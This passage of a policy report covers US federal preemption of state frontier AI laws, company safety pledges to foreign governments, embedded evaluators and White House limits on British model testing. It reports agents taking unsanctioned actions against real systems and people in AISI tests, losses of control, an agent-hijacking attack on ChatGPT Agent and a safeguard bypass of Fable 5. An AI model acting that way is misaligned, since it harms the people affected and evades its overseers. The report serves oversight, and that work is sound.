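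Courts would probably have to decide what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they date from January 2026. A company could reply that Congress forbade states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them. The sponsors' summary supports the company, but judges give more weight to the statute than to a summary.

The ban protects developers of AI models of any size, but the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. A company that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power might not have to report to the federal government, and no state could require it to report either.

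The bill leaves four kinds of state law alone:

- laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers;
- rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems, provided these do not impose duties on how developers build or release models;
- protections for children;
- rules on the state's own purchases and use of AI.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably go ahead, since it relies on old laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Foreign officials could then keep learning from such lawsuits, as they did when the complaint disclosed more than 80 losses of control. California might also refuse to buy AI from companies that do not publish a safety framework. A court would have to decide whether that was ordinary purchasing or a way around the ban.

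Section 9 does not mention orders to halt a model or limits on recursive self-improvement, both of which California's governor proposed in November. The express ban might not cover those powers, but courts could still block them under conflict preemption. A developer would argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the bill's emergency procedure, which includes federal hearings and deadlines.

### What the federal government would do instead

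The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide companies into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the new official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill counts loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not require it to do.

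Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a frontier AI framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework, and an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer followed it. The developer would publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

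The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is harder to judge than whether the company keeps its own promises. It would see unredacted records and could question staff.

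However, the standard for this review is rather loose, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a lot of risk. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so gains to American customers might offset dangers to people in Kenya who get little from the model.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison. By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

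State attorneys general would keep a role. They could opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries sent to Commerce, so California might know more about frontier models under the federal law than under its own, even though it could no longer write the reporting rules. State attorneys general could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

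The ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the President signed the bill. Companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If a court read the ban as covering existing laws, California's incident rule could lapse months before the federal one began.

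The July text also omits the June draft's whistleblower protection. SB 53's own protection would probably survive, because it concerns how a company treats its employees, which none of the three barred subjects covers.

### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would turn the ban into what she calls "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public.

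*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

If the federal law sets a floor, courts will need a way to decide which law is stronger. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the 72 hours in the July text, but it also protects whistleblowers, which the July text does not. If courts compared the laws as wholes, California might lose its whistleblower rule because its reporting deadline was too slow, whereas if they compared them clause by clause, it would lose only the deadline. Comparing clause by clause would be better for anybody who relies on SB 53, including foreign governments, and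 Congress could write that method into the bill.

### One national rule, or fifty states

*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the June draft as a way to give companies "a clear national standard" for developing models. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, makes a fuller case for a national standard. He argues that states may define AI products differently and make contradictory demands. Some online safety laws, for instance, require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. He thinks small companies would suffer most and might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

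His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is weak evidence for displacing SB 53 in particular, because it covers all kinds of state AI laws.

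The industry's complaints apply much better to those other laws than to the frontier laws. New York modelled its frontier law closely on California's, so companies face few conflicting demands, and no small business trains a model with 10^26 operations. A better argument for a national frontier law is that the danger crosses state lines and the federal government has tools that states lack, such as access to intelligence and the power to stop a model everywhere. Fiefia accepts much of this argument. He opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

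The states reply that they acted because Congress did not. They can also try out rules that Congress may later adopt, and the June draft's frontier provisions do appear to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggests that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave real contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would then face one demanding standard in practice, because states would have little reason to add to it.

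Butler's position seems the most sensible for frontier models. A company can reasonably object to filing three different incident forms, and Congress could solve that by making one federal form acceptable everywhere. But that objection doesn't justify preventing states from responding when a model does something the federal law failed to anticipate.

### After the midterm elections

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. Neither appears to have happened by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill up to early September beyond its referral to two committees. By mid-November its support had grown to 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

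Congress is unlikely to override the state laws before the end of the year. The defence bill is again the obvious place to add such a measure, but this time the campaign to add AI provisions to it is about chip exports to China. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs.

That Congress will be very different, with Democrats holding at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines and protection for whistleblowers.

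These results make a federal ceiling on state laws much less likely, but they do not guarantee a federal floor. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, and Democrats are four short. Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. He has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws and would probably resist a bill that protects the strongest of them.

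A compromise is possible, since members of both parties support audits and incident reporting. But Trahan's bill will also compete with stricter proposals, such as one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. If several of those states pass frontier laws that differ from California's, the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws will become more accurate, and some Democrats in Congress may find a single national rule more attractive.

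### SB 53 under a ceiling, a floor and no statute

The comparison below uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act as the ceiling and Trahan's November outline as the floor. It assumes that courts would apply the act to existing state laws.

| | Ceiling | Floor | No federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety frameworks | Federal duty with federal minimum standards | The same, and California may demand more | SB 53's duty, with most of the content left to companies |
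| A model escapes and nobody is hurt | Report to Commerce within 72 hours, which California's Attorney General can also receive | The same or wider | No report required by SB 53 |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, and reviews every six months for the largest companies | The same or stricter | None in California yet; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| State rules after a new kind of accident | Not on the three barred subjects | Allowed if stricter | Allowed |

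Under the ceiling, Canada would lose California as an independent rule-maker on these subjects but might still be better off. If a model escaped from a test and injured a patient in Ottawa, Commerce would know within three days. Federal officials could call their Canadian counterparts without worrying about the Compact Clause, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A federal statute would also outlast the President who signed it, unlike an executive order.

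The bill does not require Commerce to tell Canada about incidents. It restricts incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, and Congress would receive only an annual summary, with company details removed, from January 2028. If the administration were on bad terms with Ottawa, Canada would have to rely on whatever companies publish. California could not respond by writing a better reporting rule, and the Attorney General's copies of the federal reports would be subject to rules that Commerce has yet to write.

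The floor would serve Canada best. Canada would get whatever the federal government was willing to share, and California could still require more of companies if Commerce enforced the law weakly. A stricter state rule would also benefit Canadians without any agreement.

Without a federal statute, Canada can still read the documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish, but companies don't have to tell California or the Commerce Department about a model's escape if it injures nobody. California's proposed 48-hour rule could partly fix this in 2027. The Justice Department could still sue over SB 53, but it would need grounds other than a federal AI safety law.

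Foreign governments interested in working with California thus also have reason to support a federal frontier law, provided it leaves stronger state laws in place. They still have some time to influence it, because Trahan has not published her new text. Canadian diplomats in Washington could ask her to add a sentence that lets Commerce send an incident report to the government of any country where the incident caused harm.

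## What do companies offer foreign governments directly?

A foreign government can also ask AI developers for promises directly, without waiting for Congress or a state legislature. The Compact Clause restricts states, not companies, so OpenAI could promise to warn Canada about any incident that affects Canadians. Companies have made promises to foreign governments in four forms.

| Form | What the company promises | Who can check | What follows a breach |
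|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to many governments (Seoul, 2024) | To publish a safety framework and hold back a model that is too dangerous | Anyone, but only from what the company publishes | Bad publicity |
| Signed code (EU, 2025) | To meet the EU AI Act's duties in the way the code describes | The European Commission | Closer scrutiny and possible fines under the Act |
| MOU with one government | To cooperate, usually on investment and public services as well as safety | The two parties | Nothing a court could enforce |
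| Testing agreement with AISI | To let AISI test models, often before release | AISI, for the models it receives | AISI can complain in public |

### The Seoul pledges

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

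In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below the thresholds.

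The pledges that Britain and South Korea announced gave foreign governments less than the announcement suggested. Companies promised to take advice on thresholds from their "home governments" where appropriate, and to share unpublished details with "trusted actors", including those governments. The text defines a home government as the government of the country where a company is headquartered. For Anthropic and OpenAI that is the US government, so Britain and South Korea gained no special claim to the details.

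The companies' approach to any of the commitments may also "evolve", provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

### What the compliance studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published the framework they promised, while six others, including Inflection AI and France's Mistral, had not. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

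Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best clause on each point would have scored 54%.

These scores rate the companies' written frameworks against an intentionally high standard, so a score of 18% does not show that a company broke its promises. A company may also do more than it writes down. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason to treat the ranking with some care.

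Ten of the twelve companies had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. But many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company broke a commitment. None of the companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

Stelling and colleagues also describe a clear case of a company breaking a commitment. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies normally publish them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds.

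A second study looked at companies' conduct against an older set of promises, the eight commitments made to President Biden's White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

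The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them received zero. The study counted only public evidence from the companies themselves, so some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The main difficulty with unverified promises is that a foreign government can't tell a company that keeps quiet about its precautions from one that has none, and the White House had set up no way to check.

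### The EU's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code can follow it to prove that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that refuse to sign have to prove this in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction (Kroet 2025).

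A company that signs the EU code of practice gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, and could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI Act also puts pressure on companies that the Seoul pledges never did, because it allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta declined.

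The code also gives the EU's AI Office information that other governments lack. Signatories that build the most advanced models must send the office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Canadian officials, for example, can read only what those companies publish.

It is less certain that the EU would use its powers against an American company. Leicht, whose scepticism about these countries' laws Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Even so, this is the only one of the four forms that lets a foreign government itself punish a company. Few governments could copy it, because it depends on having a market that companies are unwilling to leave.

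### Memoranda and testing agreements

Britain signed an MOU with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding. They deal mainly with using the companies' models in public services and with economic benefits for Britain. They also cover cooperation with AISI on security.

Putting safety promises in the same agreement as data centres and tools for civil servants weakens the government's position. A minister who thinks the company is slow to share safety information can threaten to end the cooperation, but the government might then lose a data centre or a tool that civil servants already use. A government would do better to put safety promises in a separate document.

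Testing agreements, such as those AISI has with OpenAI and Anthropic, are narrower and have produced more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work with both government bodies, including attempts to defeat the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

OpenAI's most detailed example comes from its American partner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent in an attack that succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites, a risk that nobody could have discovered by reading OpenAI's safety framework.

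AISI can also observe model misbehavior directly. In July 2026 it published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests, with 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Direct observation is better evidence than a company's summary, but these events show that a government tester needs strong containment of its own.

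Developers have been slow to honour such agreements before. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Britain had no legal remedy if they didn't. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

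In autumn 2026, after a dispute over access, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 contained one of the clearest promises in the industry. Stelling and colleagues quote the company describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A foreign government could reasonably have read this as a promise to stop if necessary, whatever competitors did.

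Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its promise to pause now depends on how fast other companies are moving, which Anthropic judges for itself.

There is a serious argument for the change, because if the most careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may build the same dangerous model a few months later, and the pause will have protected nobody. But the new condition removes most of the promise's value to outsiders. Frontier developers are closely matched, so a company will seldom be sure it has a large lead, and the pressure to continue is greatest when the race is closest. If every developer adopted the same rule, perhaps none would ever have to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards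 across the industry.

In the Seoul text, companies promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, but a company may revise its approach if it gives public reasons, so the text did not prevent the change. Britain and South Korea had no right to object to the change or to hear about it before anyone else.

The new policy does require Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders can examine. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on using AI to do AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. A foreign ministry could learn a good deal from that exchange, but it could not make Anthropic redo the analysis.

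### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could watch a model's training and talk to the people who build it, which would answer the complaint that nobody can check companies' claims.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consultancy. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

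METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.

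OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. The terms vary a good deal between the four assessors, as the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
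- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
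- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This is useful work, and no law required OpenAI to allow it. But the assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what a foreign government relying on those rules would most like to know.

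Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the assessment is not independent because OpenAI has so much control over it. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but former OpenAI safety researchers made much the same criticism. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to an accord with the White House. Altman has not fulfilled the larger promise he made in September.

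Even full access would leave some questions open. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators may learn little from tests about how a model behaves in other settings.

Neither company made these pledges to a foreign government. Foreign officials can read what the evaluators publish, as anyone can, but they can't choose which questions the evaluators investigate. Britain's next step would be to ask Anthropic to give AISI staff the same terms as METR.

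### Could California enforce a promise made to Britain?

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, which suggests a way to make promises to foreign governments enforceable. Suppose a developer promises Britain that AISI will have access to every new frontier model for four weeks before release, and includes that promise in its framework. If it then releases a model without giving AISI any access, it has broken California law, and the state's Attorney General can sue.

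The argument is sound but limited. The framework must already explain how the company uses outside evaluators, so a promise about AISI would fit there. California and Britain would not need an agreement, which avoids the constitutional problems of state diplomacy. New York's law requires identical frameworks and would add a second enforcer from January 2027.

However, a pledge might not count under SB 53 if it appears only in a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the law's requirements and kept its better-known safety policy as a voluntary one. The wording matters too, because a company that says it "may consider" inviting AISI hasn't broken its pledge if it doesn't. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

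The rule on amendments is the larger weakness. A developer that changes its framework does not need anyone's approval, its published justification does not have to be a good one, and the 30-day deadline for publishing runs from the change itself. A company that wanted to escape its promise to Britain could therefore proceed as follows:

1. On 1 March 2027 it deletes the sentence about AISI from its framework.
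2. On 2 March it releases the model without showing it to AISI.
3. On 31 March it publishes the new framework, explaining that competitors were moving faster.

On a literal reading, the company has met the deadline. California could respond that the old promise was still on the website on 2 March, so the company either broke its published framework or misled the public about following it. California's argument seems stronger, since the law would otherwise allow secret exemptions, but no court has ruled on it. A company could avoid the question by publishing the change the day before it releases the model.

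SB 53 thus prevents a company from quietly breaking a promise, but lets it withdraw the promise openly. Britain would still benefit somewhat, because it would learn that the arrangement had ended and could complain before the next model.

A foreign government could also ask the company to state in its framework that any change to the sentence about AISI takes effect only 90 days after the change is published. A company that removed the sentence sooner would arguably have violated the framework then in force. Nobody has tested such a clause, but SB 53 does not forbid it, and a company that means to keep its promise loses little by agreeing.

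Older laws may also give public promises some force. In his suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a company could not escape liability for a misleading assurance by deleting it. OpenAI says it has been transparent about its models' misbehaviour.

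The most binding option is a contract. In 2020 California turned its informal deal with carmakers into individual contracts, and a foreign government could do something similar when it buys AI services. The British government, for example, might make four weeks of testing by AISI a condition of a contract to supply hospitals. The developer could not change that condition alone, and Britain could go to court without relying on California's Attorney General. However, the contract would last only as long as the purchase, and a company that disliked the condition could decline the business.

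### Should a government deal with companies at all?

The best reason to deal with companies is that they control the models. A developer can give a tester access the same day, repair a flaw within days and change a model for users in every country at once. If an escaped AI agent disrupted a hospital in Ottawa, the developer's engineers could phone the hospital before Californian officials received a report. Companies also gain from outside testing, because a government laboratory may find a weakness that their own staff missed. AISI's expertise is therefore useful to them, and is probably Britain's strongest bargaining chip.

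Voluntary arrangements can also lead to law. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who thinks such commitments may become shared assessment methods and market expectations that work much like regulation. The Seoul frameworks offer some support for this view, since California and the EU now both require similar documents.

But a company answers to its owners and customers. It is most likely to withhold information when a model is commercially important or an incident is embarrassing, which is when foreign governments need the information most. Nobody elected its executives to decide which countries count as trusted. If a developer gives Britain a month with a new model and gives Kenya no access, Kenyans cannot challenge that decision in any parliament or court.

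Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that choose not to make them. Meta could decline to sign the EU's code. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

Small countries have the weakest bargaining position. Schwab and colleagues point out that much AI policy outside the United States and China aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, such as computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. For many governments, this is the more urgent concern. A ministry that wants a developer to open an office or support its national language has little leverage to insist on inspecting the developer's models, because the developer can open the office in a neighbouring country instead.

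Governments can reduce this disadvantage by negotiating together. The 22 signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal could write one standard agreement and ask every frontier developer to sign it. The agreement could cover early access for a shared team of testers and direct warning of incidents that affect any of the countries' citizens. A company that can ignore Kenya would find it harder to refuse Kenya, Germany, Canada and Australia at once. The countries would still need people able to do the testing, so a small government might get more from lending two good engineers to AISI than from signing its own MOU.

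## Can Washington stop companies from cooperating abroad?

The US government could object to a testing agreement even if Kenya, Germany and Canada persuaded every frontier developer to sign it. In September 2026, the US government reportedly objected to AISI's early access to American models, the best-established arrangement of this kind.

### The September request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber policy, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to two anonymous sources, a senior US official and a person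 familiar with the matter. An anonymous British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Nobody has published the request or cited a legal basis for it. The cyber director's office can't license exports or fine a developer, so the companies were probably free to refuse.

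Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has confirmed it did not test before release. Anthropic released it to selected American organisations in early September and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, according to the technology site tbreak. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missed testing in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI as saying that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable before their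 release.

The White House request may explain why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but Anthropic has given no public reason. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted it to selected American organisations after a US review. In August Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations because its security controls had failed during one, and that pause alone could have kept AISI from testing Mythos 5.1.

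Britain kept some access. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September and published results on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. The results show that AISI had recently examined OpenAI's strongest model, but because the tests came earlier, they don't prove that access continued after the request. This could also fit the US official's account, if American agencies had reviewed Astra first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model, but AISI has publicly acknowledged only the case of Mythos 5.1.

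On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI, in a published letter |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Two unnamed sources in Politico and an unnamed British official |
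| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph, without public confirmation from Washington |
| AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, in a speech |

### How long it lasted and why it ended

Seventeen days passed between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The request may be older, since the US official described a standing policy. The British government seldom clarifies such matters. In January Narayan told Parliament that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

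The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the US reversal. In his speech he described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said the gathering helped secure the breakthrough. He also spoke of working to "retain" access, without acknowledging that Britain had lost any. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The reversal may instead have come because American testers had finished their review.

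The testing of Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the request has ended, because the September reports named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. The Telegraph's account of the reversal covers all three companies (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). But Narayan did not list the other models under test, and nobody has publicly confirmed that AISI now has Mythos 5.1.

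### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

The White House had used the same method in June, when two of its offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN.

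A White House official later told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* casts doubt on this by reporting that developers will need explicit government approval for their lists of trusted partners.

A request has no legal force, so its influence depends on what else a company wants from the government. When OpenAI received the GPT-5.6 request, the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. A developer may also want to win federal contracts or have its views considered favorably when Congress writes an AI law. Displeasing the White House could easily cost it more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

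A company would struggle to fight such pressure in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to make businesses punish or suppress someone's speech. A developer that relied on this case would have to prove a threat and persuade a judge that giving AISI a model is a form of speech. Most companies would rather wait a few weeks than sue. AISI could hardly sue on their behalf, because its access depends on their consent.

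The rules behind the requests are also secret. In May Reuters described a planned executive order under which developers would notify the government before major releases and could share models with federal agencies up to 90 days before launch. Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June. The administration then wrote a more detailed security framework but declined to publish it, and groups from the left and right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, know the details, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. A British official therefore can't check whether a developer is withholding a model because of the framework or for its own reasons.

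### The export order against Anthropic

Export controls are much stronger than a request because violating them is illegal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a sensitive product abroad or shares the product's technology with a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export").

On 12 June 2026 the department used this power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. The control covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

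Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls with officials that the bypass was not a real jailbreak (a method that removes a model's safeguards). He did not convince them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

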